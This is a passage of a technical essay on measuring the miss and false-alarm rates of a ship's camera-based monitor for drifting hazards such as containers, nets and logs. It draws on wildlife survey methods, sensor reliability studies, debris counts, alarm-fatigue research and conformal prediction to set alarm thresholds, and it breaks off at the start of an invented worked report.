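*Refining estimates of availability bias to improve assessments of the conservation status*, a study of dolphin surveys, distinguishes perception bias, where observers miss an animal they could have seen, from availability bias, where the animal is under water and nobody could have seen it. A second lookout helps only with perception bias. Zitterbart and colleagues modelled availability for whales from published dive times. They estimated that 99% of whales that dive for ten minutes would be available for detection, but only 45% of those that dive for an hour. A ship team could measure availability for containers by recording how often waves hide a replica floating at a known position.

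A second observer is more likely to find what the first misses if it works differently. Two colour cameras side by side would share nearly all their weaknesses. *Mark recapture distance sampling* (Rankin, Oedekoven and Archer, 2020) used acoustic detections to estimate the share of dolphins that shipboard observers had missed. A container makes no useful sound, but a thermal camera works in the dark, and a drone flying ahead can look down into the wave troughs.

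### Comparing several sensors without a reference

Car makers have a similar problem, because checking a sensor on the road normally requires a better sensor or people to label the recordings. In *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information*, Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2019) developed a way to estimate several sensors' error rates at once without knowing which were right.

The method considers one area that all the sensors cover. At each moment the area either contains an object or doesn't, and each sensor reports yes or no. Let o be the chance that an object is present, d each sensor's chance of detecting an object, and f its chance of reporting one that isn't there. If three sensors err independently, the chance that the first two report an object and the third doesn't is

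o × d₁ × d₂ × (1 − d₃) + (1 − o) × f₁ × f₂ × (1 − f₃)

Each of the eight possible combinations of reports has a similar formula. A computer counts how often each combination occurs and finds the values of o, d and f that best fit the counts.

Three sensors provide just enough information for this. The shares of the eight combinations add up to one, so only seven of them are independent, which is enough to estimate the seven unknowns. Two sensors would provide three independent shares for five unknowns. The capture-recapture estimate needs only two observers because people have already confirmed that every object is real.

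Three sensors provide just enough data to estimate their error rates, but not enough to also check whether their errors are independent. If all three miss the same low object, their reports are identical to those for empty water, and all three appear more reliable than they are. In simulated data, Berk and colleagues recovered the correct error rates as long as their model adequately described the dependence between sensors. They say the main challenge is checking that model without a reference.

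*Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the error rate allowed for each sensor depends on whether the sensors err independently. The target is one error in a billion hours for a car that registers an object when two of its three sensors agree. If the sensors err independently, each can make about 1.5 errors per 1,000 hours, which a team can check in roughly 1,000 hours of driving. If they always err together, each sensor has to meet the billion-hour target alone. The researchers expect only weak dependence between radar, cameras and lidar, but call for more research to measure it.

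Tests on real data have had mixed results. *Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) applied the method to an area covered by five sensors and compared the results with human labels and high-resolution lidar. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but were not exact. In *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth*, Kryda, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used recordings from the self-driving company Waymo. They could get close to the true values, but the estimates were sensitive to the parameter settings, and a team without labels would not know which settings to trust. The method is therefore too uncertain to tell a 5% miss rate from a 15% one, though it could show that one sensor is much worse than the others.

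These tests also check whether an object is present, not whether it is novel. To use the method for a novelty monitor, the team would first have to remove known boats and buoys from the other sensors' reports.

### Evidence that arrives later

Some misses become known weeks or months after the voyage, for example when an inspector finds a dent in the hull, a passing boat reports a drifting raft, or the company buys a better model and runs it on old recordings.

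Hull damage is strong evidence of an object, but it provides no evidence of objects the ship passed without touching. If a ship had a 10% chance of hitting each novel object its monitor missed, it could miss 28 of them and still have about a 5% chance of hitting none. Soft or light objects may leave no mark, and a dent found in dry dock may be impossible to link to a particular voyage. The MASS Code's 30-day minimum for storing logged data could expire long before the dry-dock inspection.

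Near-miss reports include objects that the ship did not hit, but only if someone saw and reported them, so large, bright objects in daylight are over-represented. Crew logs have the same weakness and may record a change of course without the reason. If the crew relies on the monitor to point out unusual objects, the log will contain few that the monitor missed. A ship without a crew has no crew log, though its remote operators may keep a log.

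A newer model can check every hour of old footage at little expense if the company kept the images. If the old monitor raised timely alarms for 40 novel objects and the new model finds eight others, the old monitor missed at least 8 of 48, or 17%. The capture-recapture formula doesn't suit these counts because both models use the same images and may share training data, so they are likely to miss many of the same objects. A newer model of a different type, such as one trained on empty water, would be a better check on a monitor that compares descriptions. People have to review the new model's finds, or its false alarms will count as the old monitor's misses.

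An object may have been present even if nobody reported it, and medical studies face a similar problem when they don't fully check negative results. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of a lung scan for blood clots in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had the full X-ray examination of their blood vessels. For the other 74, the researchers relied on whether signs of a clot appeared later. According to the article, using a weaker check for negative results makes a test look better than it is. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*, a review of methods, says the error can go in either direction. The direction is easier to predict on a ship, because an object that nobody hit, saw or reported counts as absent, which makes the miss rate too low.

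Later evidence still helps the team plan an audit. If the team finds ten missed objects this way, it can look up the monitor's scores for them. If six scored far below the threshold, the team should not concentrate its labels just under it.

### Cost, assumptions and direction of error

| Method | Main cost | Main assumption | Likely error in the miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Labelling, up to tens of thousands of images | Reviewers can see the objects in the footage | Very uncertain with few labels; too low if the camera did not show the objects clearly |
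| Audit weighted towards the threshold | Fewer labels for the same precision, if most misses score near the threshold | The sample includes enough low-scoring images | Often too low, occasionally far too high |
| Second observer | Another sensor or a lookout, plus matching and review | The observers find objects independently | Too low if they share blind spots; too high if the team fails to match objects |
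| Several sensors without a reference | At least three overlapping sensors and statistical modelling | The model describes shared errors correctly | Too low if the model ignores shared misses |
| Later evidence | Collecting reports, storing footage and reviewing finds | Misses leave some trace | Too low |

Most of these errors make the monitor look better than it is. So if the methods disagree, the team should take the higher miss rate seriously unless it can trace the difference to poor matching, false detections by the second observer, or one heavily weighted image.

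A team with radar or a lookout can also use their reports to direct the audit. Suppose the second observer reported something unexplained during 1,500 of the 359,000 unflagged images. The team reviews all 1,500 and draws its other 500 images at random from the rest. It is then certain to review a container with a very low monitor score but a clear radar echo, and it counts that container only once because the image was not chosen at random. Objects that neither the monitor nor the second observer noticed can enter the estimate only through the 500 random images, each of which represents 715. If reviewers find nothing in those 500, up to about 2,100 missed images could remain.

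## How rare encounters are and what an alarm is then worth

Staged trials and footage audits estimate the share of encounters that the monitor misses. How often a miss happens also depends on how often the ship meets a novel object:

misses per voyage hour = encounters per voyage hour × missed-novelty rate

If the missed-novelty rate is 15%, as in the example with 60 staged passes, a ship with one encounter per 1,000 hours has a miss about every 6,700 hours, and a ship with one per 100 hours has a miss about every 670 hours. A test set can be used to estimate the missed-novelty rate but not the encounter rate, because the team decides how many novel objects to put in it.

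Researchers studying collisions between ships and whales separate the factors in much the same way. *Shipping routes through core habitat of endangered sperm whales* starts from the number of collisions that would occur if neither ship nor whale reacted, then allows for how often a reaction prevents contact. *Vessel strike encounter risk model informs mortality risk* first calculates how often a ship comes within one body length (13.5 metres) of a whale, then considers whether the whale avoids the ship or is too deep to be hit.

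### Counting what floats

For drifting objects, the encounter rate is roughly

encounters per hour = objects per square kilometre × corridor width × speed

A ship moving at 12 knots (22.2 km/h) that has to react to anything within 100 metres either side of its track covers 22.2 × 0.2, or about 4.4 square kilometres an hour. *High mortality of blue, humpback and fin whales* estimates ship strikes from similar quantities.

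The best-known count of novel objects is the number of containers that fall overboard. According to the World Shipping Council's *Estimate of Containers Lost at Sea* (2026), ships lost about 1,478 containers in 2025 out of roughly 280 million carried. The estimate comes from a survey of member companies, which operate more than 90% of the world's container capacity. The resulting rate of 0.0005% is the chance that a given container goes overboard, not the chance that a ship meets one.

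To get an encounter rate, the team also has to assume how long containers float. If the average is one month, about 120 are adrift at any time. If these were spread evenly over the world's 361 million square kilometres of ocean, a ship would encounter one every 660,000 hours. The loss figure may be too low, since the analysis company Lloyd's List Intelligence told the Associated Press in 2024 that under-reporting was rampant. But even with ten times as many containers, a ship would encounter only one every 66,000 hours.

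The assumption that lost containers are spread evenly is worse than the assumed loss figure. *Container Losses at Sea More Than Doubled in 2025* (Schuler, 2026) reports that one incident accounted for 640 of the containers lost in 2025, and that the yearly total has ranged from 221 in 2023 to 5,578 in 2013. If 100 containers from one accident floated in a square 100 kilometres across, a ship inside the square would meet one about every 23 hours.

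Surveys of floating debris are more useful because they count objects per square kilometre. *Basin-scale quantification and mapping of floating marine debris in the Mediterranean* estimates from an aerial survey that 2.9 million objects longer than 30 centimetres float in that sea, after correcting for those the observers missed. That is a little over one per square kilometre, or about five an hour in the ship's corridor. *Amount, composition, and spatial distribution of floating macro litter* found two to five per square kilometre on fixed routes in the same sea. Plastic made up more than 80% of that litter, and few watch officers would change course for a plastic crate. If one in 5,000 of the 2.9 million objects mattered to navigation, the ship would encounter one about every 1,000 hours.

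The counts also depend heavily on the smallest size included and on how observers searched. Observers on an Italian navy sailing ship counted everything longer than 2.5 centimetres in a strip 10 metres wide and found an average of 492 man-made items per square kilometre (*Visual observations of floating macro litter around Italy (Mediterranean Sea)*). With the same nominal minimum size, *Identifying macrofloating debris hotspots in the Mediterranean Sea applying multiplatform methodologies* (2024) reports 1.88 items per square kilometre from aircraft and 0.89 from research vessels. A survey is therefore useful to a ship only if it reports large objects separately.

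In *Evidence that the Great Pacific Garbage Patch is rapidly accumulating plastic*, Lebreton, Slat and colleagues (2018) photographed 311 square kilometres of ocean between California and Hawaii from an aircraft and recorded 969 objects longer than 50 centimetres. About 29% were bundled fishing nets, which some teams will count as novel objects. At that density, the ship would meet about four bundled nets an hour. The true number is probably higher, because the observers left out anything that might have been sun glint or a breaking wave.

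### Collisions in ocean races

Race reports come closer to what a ship owner fears, but they mostly count collisions. In *Hidden Dangers from Floating Objects*, Tibbits writes that seven of the 29 skippers who started the 2016–17 Vendée Globe, a non-stop solo race around the world, reported hitting unidentified floating objects. The winner took 74 days (Scuttlebutt Sailing News, *Attrition, completion for Vendée Globe*, 2025). If every boat had spent that long at sea, the fleet would have sailed about 51,500 hours, or about 7,400 hours per reported collision. The figure is rough because some boats retired early and others took longer than the winner.

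Encounters must be more frequent than collisions, because a boat passes many objects without touching them. A racing yacht is about 6 metres wide, and the ship's corridor is 200 metres wide, or 33 times as much. If objects are scattered at random and the skippers avoided none, one collision per 7,400 hours implies about one encounter per 220 hours. Some of these objects would have been whales or debris below the surface, which a camera may not detect. A race spokesperson told Ocean Navigator that most of the skippers could not say what they had hit.

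Collision records leave out many collisions. US Sailing's *Marine Strike Log Uses Citizen Science to Help Protect Sailors, Sea Animals* reports that sailing has no systematic reporting requirement, so strikes often make the news only when they hurt a boat's results. The Marine Strike Log has grown from 60 reports to nearly 1,000, according to Yachting World, partly because of a search for old cases. The magazine adds that sailors easily forget hitting a log but remember hitting a whale. An earlier study, *Collisions of sailing vessels with cetaceans worldwide*, found 111 collisions and 57 near misses between 1966 and 2010. Nobody can turn these totals into a rate without knowing the number of hours sailed.

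Accident databases for merchant ships are likely to miss even more. A Naval Group manager quoted in IMOCA's *Collisions at sea* says race boats are more easily damaged than other vessels, so a large ship may hit the same object without anyone on board noticing. (IMOCA is the class of boat that sails the Vendée Globe.)

Strikes also cluster. Foxall (2023), in *Sailing & Biodiversity*, reports that in a 2016 transatlantic race, eight of 14 boats had at least 16 strikes within 36 hours, apparently with large sea animals. That is at least one strike per 32 boat-hours, more than 200 times the Vendée Globe rate. In *Assessing cetacean encounter risk in offshore racing*, Virgili, Fournier and colleagues (2025) used a model that predicted 4.1 encounters with large whales between Dover and Gibraltar, compared with 1.7 on the much longer route from Newport, United States, to Skagen, Denmark.

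| Evidence | Rough rate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Container losses, spread evenly | 1 per 660,000 hours | Encounters with one kind of object |
| Vendée Globe 2016–17 | 1 per 7,400 hours | Reported collisions only |
| The same, scaled to a 200-metre corridor | 1 per 220 hours | Encounters, including objects a camera may not see |
| Bundled nets in the Pacific patch | 4 per hour | Encounters, in one of the most littered parts of the ocean |
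| Mediterranean debris over 30 cm | 5 per hour | Encounters, mostly with irrelevant litter |

One encounter per 1,000 hours is a reasonable round number for an example, but on current evidence the rate could be ten times higher or lower. Reports that include objects nobody hit may provide better data. According to IMOCA's *Collision Avoidance*, crews in the main IMOCA races have been able to report hazards through their navigation software since 2023. Ships that sight a drifting container have also had to report it since 1 January 2026, according to Schuler.

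### How many alarms are real

Suppose a ship encounters one novel object per 1,000 hours, and its monitor detects 90% of such objects in time and averages 0.45 false alarms a day, the rate MARSS reported for its man-overboard system. In 1,000 hours, the monitor raises on average 0.9 true alarms and about 19 false ones (0.45 × 1,000 / 24), so about one alarm in 22 is real.

| Encounter rate (illustrative) | True alarms per 1,000 hours | False alarms per 1,000 hours | Alarms that are real |
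|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 hours | 9 | 19 | 1 in 3 |
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 0.9 | 19 | 1 in 22 |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 0.09 | 19 | 1 in 209 |

The monitor, its AUROC and its miss rate are the same in every row, so a supplier that quotes the share of alarms that are real should also state the encounter rate used to calculate it. Uncertainty about the false alarm rate matters much less here. Across the interval of 0.33 to 0.62 false alarms a day, the share in the middle row changes only from one in 16 to one in 30.

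Better detection hardly increases the share of alarms that are real. If the monitor detected every object, one alarm in 20 would be real instead of one in 22. Reducing false alarms to a tenth would raise that share to one in three.

An alarm that is real one time in 22 is still informative. Without a monitor, any given hour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing an encounter. An alarm raises that chance to about 1 in 22, while an hour without one lowers it to about 1 in 10,000. The crew may find this hard to believe from experience, because there is a 41% chance that none of the alarms in the first 1,000 hours will be real.

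The ratio also changes during a voyage. In the earlier example of 72 recorded hours, the monitor raised one false alarm in 54 calm hours and ten in six hours with low sun ahead. If the encounter rate were the same in both conditions and the monitor detected 90% of objects, about one alarm in 22 would be real in calm water but only one in 1,850 with low sun ahead. Near the 100 drifting containers, about two alarms in three would be real at the average false alarm rate. An operator who has received a warning about lost cargo has good reason to take the next alarm more seriously.

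### Waiting for thirty encounters

If a team skips staged objects and waits for natural ones, 30 encounters would give a rough first estimate of the miss rate. If the monitor missed three of the 30, the estimate would be 10%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 27%.

| Encounter rate (illustrative) | Hours for 30 encounters | One ship, 3,000 hours a year | Fleet of 20 such ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100 hours | 3,000 | 1 year | 18 days |
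| 1 per 1,000 hours | 30,000 | 10 years | 6 months |
| 1 per 10,000 hours | 300,000 | 100 years | 5 years |

These are average waiting times. For a 95% chance of at least 30 encounters, the team needs to plan for an average of about 40, which takes 40,000 hours at the middle rate. Someone, such as a second observer, also has to find the encounters that the monitor missed.

At the middle rate, one ship will probably change its cameras and software several times before it has 30 encounters. The owner can avoid starting the count again by keeping the footage of every encounter, including those the old version of the monitor missed, and replaying it through each new version.

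A fleet reaches 30 encounters much faster than a single ship if its ships use the same cameras, software and threshold. But the pooled result describes the fleet's average mix of waters and may not fit a ship that sails mainly in one river mouth. The 30 encounters are also much weaker evidence than 30 independent ones if half of them come from one cargo spill, even when several ships recorded it.

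A single ship can at least put an upper limit on its encounter rate. If a careful search finds no novel object in 3,000 hours, the rate is below one per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence, provided encounters are independent and the search would have found any that occurred. To support a limit of one per 10,000 hours, the ship would need 30,000 hours with no novel object found, which is ten years at 3,000 hours a year.

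### The chance of a kind nobody has recorded

The team also needs to know how often the next object will be of a kind missing from its records. The Good-Turing estimate, which the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, answers this with a simple division:

chance that the next object is of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / total sightings

Suppose a fleet has recorded 40 novel objects: 15 tree trunks, nine nets, six containers, four pallets, two oil drums, and one each of a drifting dock, a dead whale, a home-made raft and a piece of a fish farm. Four kinds appear only once, so the estimate is 4/40, or 10%.

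This works because each sighting can be compared with the other 39 as if it had come last. The dock, the whale, the raft and the fish farm were each the only sighting of their kind, so four of the 40 sightings would have been new to someone who had seen all the rest. With so few sightings the estimate is rough, with a standard error of about six percentage points.

The estimate helps the team allow for objects nobody thought to stage. Suppose 10% of encounters are with new kinds of object, and the monitor misses 6% of encounters with recorded kinds. Even if it missed every object of a new kind, its overall miss rate would be 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 15%. If new kinds made up 20% of encounters, which is consistent with the standard error, the rate would be about 25%.

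This calculation needs a record that does not depend on the monitor. If the fleet records only objects that set off an alarm, the kinds the monitor cannot detect are left out, and the estimate is too low. People also have to identify what they saw. Lebreton and colleagues recorded 1,595 pieces of debris of all sizes, and the only identified kind that appeared just once was a life ring, which gives an estimate of 0.06%. But they could not identify about half of the pieces. If each of those had been a different kind, the estimate would be about 50%.

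The number of kinds seen only once also depends on how finely the team divides objects into kinds. The debris survey put fishing crates and drums in one category, and splitting such categories would probably raise that number. The team should settle its list of kinds before counting, and separate two kinds only when the monitor might react to them differently.

The estimate assumes that future objects come from the same mix as past ones and that sightings are independent. The mix can change even on a familiar route. Lebreton and colleagues recount that after the 2011 tsunami in Japan, buoys, boats and floating docks reached North America within 10 to 12 months. In Hawaii, oyster-farm buoys and other floats arrived first, fridges and pallets the next year, and timber beams later still, so a record from the first year would have been a poor guide to what arrived in the third.

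The 10% figure no longer applies on a new route. A ferry that moves from open coast to a river mouth may meet flood debris that the fleet has never recorded, and the team cannot estimate how much from the old list. It should start a separate list for the new route. After the first sighting, the estimate is 1/1, or 100%, which is useless as a forecast but reflects how little the team knows. If five of the first ten sightings are of kinds seen only once, the estimate is 50%. Until the estimate falls, the team should use the new route's figure to calculate the overall miss rate, even if the old route's record is much longer.

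## Setting the threshold and deciding whether the monitor is good enough

A team that looks at its test results first can usually find a threshold that suits them. It should therefore work in this order:

1. Write down the highest acceptable false alarm rate (the alarm budget) and the highest acceptable missed-novelty rate.
2. Choose the threshold on one set of voyages and objects, the calibration set.
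3. Freeze the threshold, the software version and the merging rule.
4. Have someone outside the development team run the frozen monitor once on the sealed voyages and objects, and compare both error rates with the limits.

Blakely fixed his false-alarm budget before seeing any results, but set no minimum for detection because he would have had to choose it after seeing the numbers. A ship's team needs both limits, so it has to set the second one early too. It can start from the number of misses that the owner and the administration will accept:

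acceptable missed-novelty rate = acceptable misses per hour / encounters per hour

If the team accepts one miss per 5,000 hours and the ship has one encounter per 1,000 hours, the monitor can miss at most 20% of encounters. If encounters are ten times as frequent, the limit falls to 2%. The limit is therefore as uncertain as the encounter rate, so the team should state which rate it assumed.

### How many alarms people can handle

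Ships already produce more alarms than their crews can handle. Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) reports an average of 105 alarms an hour on one large cruise ship, where the engineers had estimated 22. When researchers watched a cruise ship leave port, they observed 42 alarms, 34 of which the watchkeeper silenced as repeating, irrelevant or illogical. The system recorded 106 alarms in that time.

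Ships' bridges also have many alarms. Smith, in *Lloyd's Register report suggests alarms could be contributing to serious incidents*, gives a peak of 74 an hour and says the hourly number in open sea has risen by 197% in less than two decades. These figures come from Schliemann-Haug's *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (2024), which surveyed 65 watchkeepers on 15 ships and recorded the bridge alarm load on two modern sister ships. The study covered only high-performing ships and no container ships or bulk carriers, so the load on an ordinary cargo ship could be quite different.

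A novelty alarm would compete with the other bridge alarms for the officer's attention. *Development of a Concept for Bridge Alert Management* describes IMO's effort to bring every alarm on the bridge into one system. An owner can't reduce this competition by removing alarms at will, since many are compulsory. *Alarm Management*, a guide from the classification society ABS, calls alarms "both mandatory and indispensable".

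The usual benchmark for alarm load helps little in setting the budget. *LR Incessant Shipboard Alarms Can Be Solved With Clear Safety Benefits* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that best practice on shore is fewer than 30 alarms an hour, and that fewer than half of the 11 ships Lloyd's Register studied met that target. One false novelty alarm a day would add almost nothing to such a total, but 30 an hour would be intolerable because each one may start a manoeuvre or require someone to take control.

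A better budget starts from the operator's time. If one person supervises several ships, the share of time spent on false alarms is

share of time busy = number of ships × false alarms per ship per hour × hours per alarm

This is also the chance that a real alarm arrives while the operator is dealing with a false one. If each false alarm takes five minutes to handle and the team wants to keep that chance below 1%, three ships can each have 0.04 false alarms an hour, or about one a day. Ten ships can each have only one every three and a half days.

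The five-minute figure is an assumption, and the team should replace it with times from its own handover trials. In a trial by Christensen and colleagues, five people imagined they were responsible for ten ferries and took control of one real boat after an alarm. All five brought it safely to a dock, but they often overlooked the display that showed when the monitor had first detected the problem, and they found the written explanation too long to read at that moment.

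The formula also leaves out the strain of watching several ships at once. In the simulator experiment by Veitch and colleagues, people did worse with three vessels than with one. That is a reason to time the handovers with as many ships as the operator will supervise in practice, though the experiment doesn't provide an acceptable alarm rate.

### What the errors cost

The team can also derive a budget from money:

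expected cost per hour = false alarms per hour × cost of a false alarm + encounters per hour × missed-novelty rate × cost of a miss

Suppose a false alarm costs $50 in delay and staff time, and a missed object has a 10% chance of causing $200,000 of damage. A miss then costs $20,000 on average. The table gives the expected cost per 1,000 hours for three thresholds, assuming a timely alarm prevents all damage.

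| Threshold | False alarms per day | Encounters missed | Cost at 1 encounter per 100 hours | At 1 per 1,000 hours | At 1 per 10,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 9 | 3% | $24,800 | $19,400 | $18,800 |
| 0.27 | 0.4 | 13% | $26,800 | $3,400 | $1,100 |
| 0.35 | 0.1 | 30% | $60,200 | $6,200 | $800 |
| No monitor | 0 | 100% | $200,000 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The cheapest threshold depends on the encounter rate, and our estimate of that rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. We therefore can't use the formula to choose a threshold precisely, but we can use it to rule out bad ones. For example, at one encounter per 10,000 hours, the lowest threshold costs nine times as much as having no monitor.

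Setting the cost of the monitor equal to the cost of having none gives the highest false alarm rate worth paying for:

break-even false alarms per hour = encounters per hour × share detected in time × cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm

With one encounter per 1,000 hours and 87% detected, the break-even rate is 0.35 false alarms an hour, or about eight a day. The operator has time for only one a day, so that limit sets the budget. With one encounter per 10,000 hours, the break-even rate drops to 0.8 a day and becomes the stricter limit. The team should use the lower of the two limits.

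Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, made a similar calculation for monitors that watch simulated robot arms. An alarm stopped the arm and restarted its task. In one test, 14% of attempts failed. The monitor caught 88% of these failures, but after an average of 133 of the 220 steps allowed, so a correct alarm saved only the remaining steps. A false alarm forced a full restart of an attempt that would have succeeded. The monitor would have been worth using only if it interrupted fewer than 1.01% of successful attempts, but it interrupted 7.25%. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at the first step, the limit would have been only 2.0–3.3%.

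These percentages depend on penalties that the researchers chose, and more false alarms are acceptable if a miss may damage the hull. But the robot results show how much the response to an alarm matters. When an alarm triggered a short recovery movement instead of a restart, the monitors' extra penalty fell to between a third and a thirteenth of what it had been. More false alarms could likewise be acceptable on a ship that slows down at an alarm instead of stopping.

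Choosing a threshold by cost alone can also produce a monitor that never raises an alarm. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds this way for eight combinations of monitor and response, and five of them raised no alarms in the final test. An owner who underestimates the cost of a miss could get the same result.

### A threshold from ordinary voyages

One way to choose the threshold uses only ordinary footage. The harbour monitor's 95% rule works this way, but it limits flagged images, whereas the budget limits alarms. The team can adapt the rule by replaying whole voyages:

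1. Start with a threshold so high that the monitor raises no alarms on the calibration voyages.
2. Lower it in small steps. At each step, apply the merging rule and count the false alarms.
3. Stop at the last threshold before the count exceeds the target.

The team should start with a high threshold and lower it, because the alarm count can fall again at very low thresholds, where separate alarms merge into one that hardly ever stops.

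The target false-alarm rate used to set the threshold has to be lower than the budget, because a monitor that only just meets the budget will probably fail the sealed test. Suppose the calibration voyages and the sealed voyages each last 480 hours, or 20 days of monitoring, and the budget is one false alarm a day. The monitor passes the sealed test if the upper end of the 95% interval for its false-alarm rate is below the budget, which allows at most 11 false alarms over the 20 days. A monitor with a true rate of 0.9 a day is within budget but has only a 5% chance of passing. With a true rate of 0.4 a day, the chance is 89%. The team therefore aims for 0.4 a day, or eight false alarms on the calibration voyages, and in this example reaches that number at a threshold of 0.27.

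In a river study in Ljubljana, Cvenkel and colleagues chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 score on their 32 annotated images. That is too few images to estimate how many alarms a crew would hear in a day. The researchers also suggest varying the threshold with the boat's position. A ship could use a lower threshold off a river mouth, where debris is common, but the team would have to measure the rates of false alarms and missed objects separately in each area.

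A threshold based on ordinary footage doesn't limit how many novel objects the monitor misses, whatever the false-alarm target. A monitor that scores half-sunken containers like empty water gets the same threshold as one that detects them all.

### A threshold from hazardous examples

The other approach sets the threshold using examples of the objects to be detected. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) did this for a warning system in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, using a few recorded hazards, and derived a limit on the share of hazards it would miss. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that ranks a new case among past ones.

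The test set specified earlier has 90 encounters, 60 of them sealed, which leaves 30 encounters with five kinds of object for calibration. The team can use these as follows:

1. For each encounter, find the highest threshold at which the alarm would still have started before the deadline. This is the encounter's score.
2. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. Choose the highest acceptable miss rate, ε. With M encounters, calculate k = ε × (M + 1) and round down.
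4. Set the threshold just below the k-th lowest score.

Suppose the six lowest of the 30 scores are 0.21, 0.23, 0.25, 0.26, 0.28 and 0.31. For a miss rate of 5%, k is 0.05 × 31 = 1.55, rounded down to 1, so the threshold goes just below 0.21. If nothing distinguishes the next encounter from these 30, its score is equally likely to take any of the 31 places in the ranking. The chance that it comes below all the others and is missed is therefore at most 1 in 31, or about 3.2%. In general, for M scores, the limit is k / (M + 1).

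Luo and colleagues write the limit slightly differently, as ε + 1/(M + 1), where ε is a setting in their algorithm. To guarantee 5% with 30 examples, they would set ε to 1.8%, which gives the same threshold here.

Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% requires at least 19 examples. With fewer, k rounds down to zero and the monitor can keep the guarantee only by alarming all the time. Luo and colleagues also prove that a warning system that relies only on the order of the scores must have a false-positive rate of at least 1 − (M + 1) × ε. With nine examples (M = 9) and a 5% limit on misses (ε = 0.05), it must flag at least half of all ordinary cases.

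In tests of the method on recorded driving data, the share of missed hazards stayed below the limit, and many of the setups had false-positive rates under 1%. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a later version for a small drone. This version used 25 unsafe flights, so the lowest miss rate it could guarantee was 1/26, or 3.8%. The guarantee held on 500 test flights, and adding examples of safe flights reduced false alarms.

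### What the guarantee leaves out

A guarantee from 19 or 30 examples is weaker than one from a staged trial, which needs 59 successes out of 59 to support a detection rate of 95%. The 3.2% is an average over all the sets of 30 encounters that the team might have recorded. The team has only one such set, and there is a 21% chance that the threshold it produces misses more than 5% of encounters. To bring that chance below 5%, the team would again need 59 examples.

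Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies to each hazard separately and that misses may still come in groups. They argue that this matters little to a driver who meets one dangerous situation in a lifetime, but could matter to a company with many vehicles. A shipping company that uses one unlucky threshold on 20 ships has the same problem on all of them.

The more serious limitation is the assumption of exchangeability, which requires every ordering of the 30 calibration encounters and the next one to be equally likely. A new kind of object breaks this assumption. We can't tell from thirty encounters with containers, logs, nets, pallets and drums how a home-made raft would rank. If new kinds made up 10% of encounters and the monitor missed them all, the overall miss rate could be about 13%. Staged encounters in calm water also aren't exchangeable with natural ones in rough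 water.

Luo and colleagues reply that a new calibration set is easy to collect when conditions change, because the method needs so few examples. A ship's team staging five encounters a day would need six days at sea to complete 30. That is practical for a new route, but recalibrating doesn't help with objects nobody has thought of. The conformal threshold is best treated as a well-founded starting point. The sealed test, which uses ten other kinds of object, shows how far the miss rate rises for new kinds.

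### When the two thresholds conflict

In the example, the alarm budget requires a threshold of at least 0.27, but a 5% limit on misses requires one just below 0.21. At 0.21 the monitor would raise nine false alarms a day, and at 0.27 it misses four of the 30 calibration encounters. No threshold meets both limits, so a team that needs a miss rate of 5% or less can reject this monitor before paying for the sealed trial.

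With a 20% limit on missed objects, k is 6 and the threshold must be below 0.31. Any threshold from 0.27 to just below 0.31 then meets both limits on the calibration set. The team should use 0.27, because it already meets the false-alarm limit and a higher threshold would miss more objects.

If there is no such overlap, the team can try to create one. Slowing the ship moves the deadline closer to the object, where the monitor's scores are usually higher. Fixing the most common causes of false alarms may also help. Lloyd's Register found that the ten most frequent alarms made up nearly 39% of all alarms on average, and work on those ten cut the alarms on one cruise ship by 21% in the first week. For a camera monitor, a lens hood or a better model of sun glint may help more than raising the threshold, and need not add misses.

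### Thresholds drift

A threshold that meets the budget on one set of recordings can exceed it on the next. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set several robot monitors to interrupt 5% of successful attempts. On new successful attempts, one monitor interrupted about 7%, another 2.3%, and a third, which used the internal signals of the robot's neural network, 26.5% on average. The third monitor ranked failures above successes well, but it was tested on held-out tasks, which were new to it in the way that the water on a new route would be new to a ship's monitor. If a ship's false alarm rate rose by the same factor, 0.4 false alarms a day would become 2.1.

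Resetting the threshold to correct the number of alarms may not restore detection. Blakely held the false-positive rate at 0.1% in both a simulated chemical plant and a real test facility. For one disturbance, an artificial oscillation in the flow, the best traditional statistical detector flagged every disturbed sample in the simulator but only 6% in the real facility. A team that resets the threshold for a new route therefore also has to remeasure misses.

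In service, the owner can check for drift by counting false alarms. At 0.4 a day, the average is 12 per 720 monitored hours. Fewer than six or more than 19 would each happen by chance only about 2% of the time, so either is a reason to investigate. A low count matters as much as a high one, because the river detector that nearly stopped raising false detections in bad weather had also stopped finding obstacles. Passing a moored replica once a month and comparing the monitor's score with earlier ones would test directly for that kind of failure.

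### Agreeing the limits

The man-overboard limits of 95% detection and one false alarm a day are a reasonable starting point, but 95% is much harder to reach for unfamiliar objects at 556 metres than for a known target close to the hull.

The team should show its proposed limits to the ship's classification society and the flag state's administration before the sealed test. It should ask which edition of the society's guidance applies, what evidence the society wants for each type of error, and whether just the measured rate or the whole interval must be below the limit. The answer to the last question can decide whether the monitor passes. For example, a monitor that misses 9 of 60 objects has a measured miss rate of 15%, which is below a limit of 20%, but the upper end of its 95% interval is 27%.

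### A worked report

The invented report below covers a ship with the threshold of 0.27 and the 60 staged passes from the earlier example.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| System | Monitor version 2.3, perception model version 5.1, one forward camera, threshold 0.27, 30-second merging rule |
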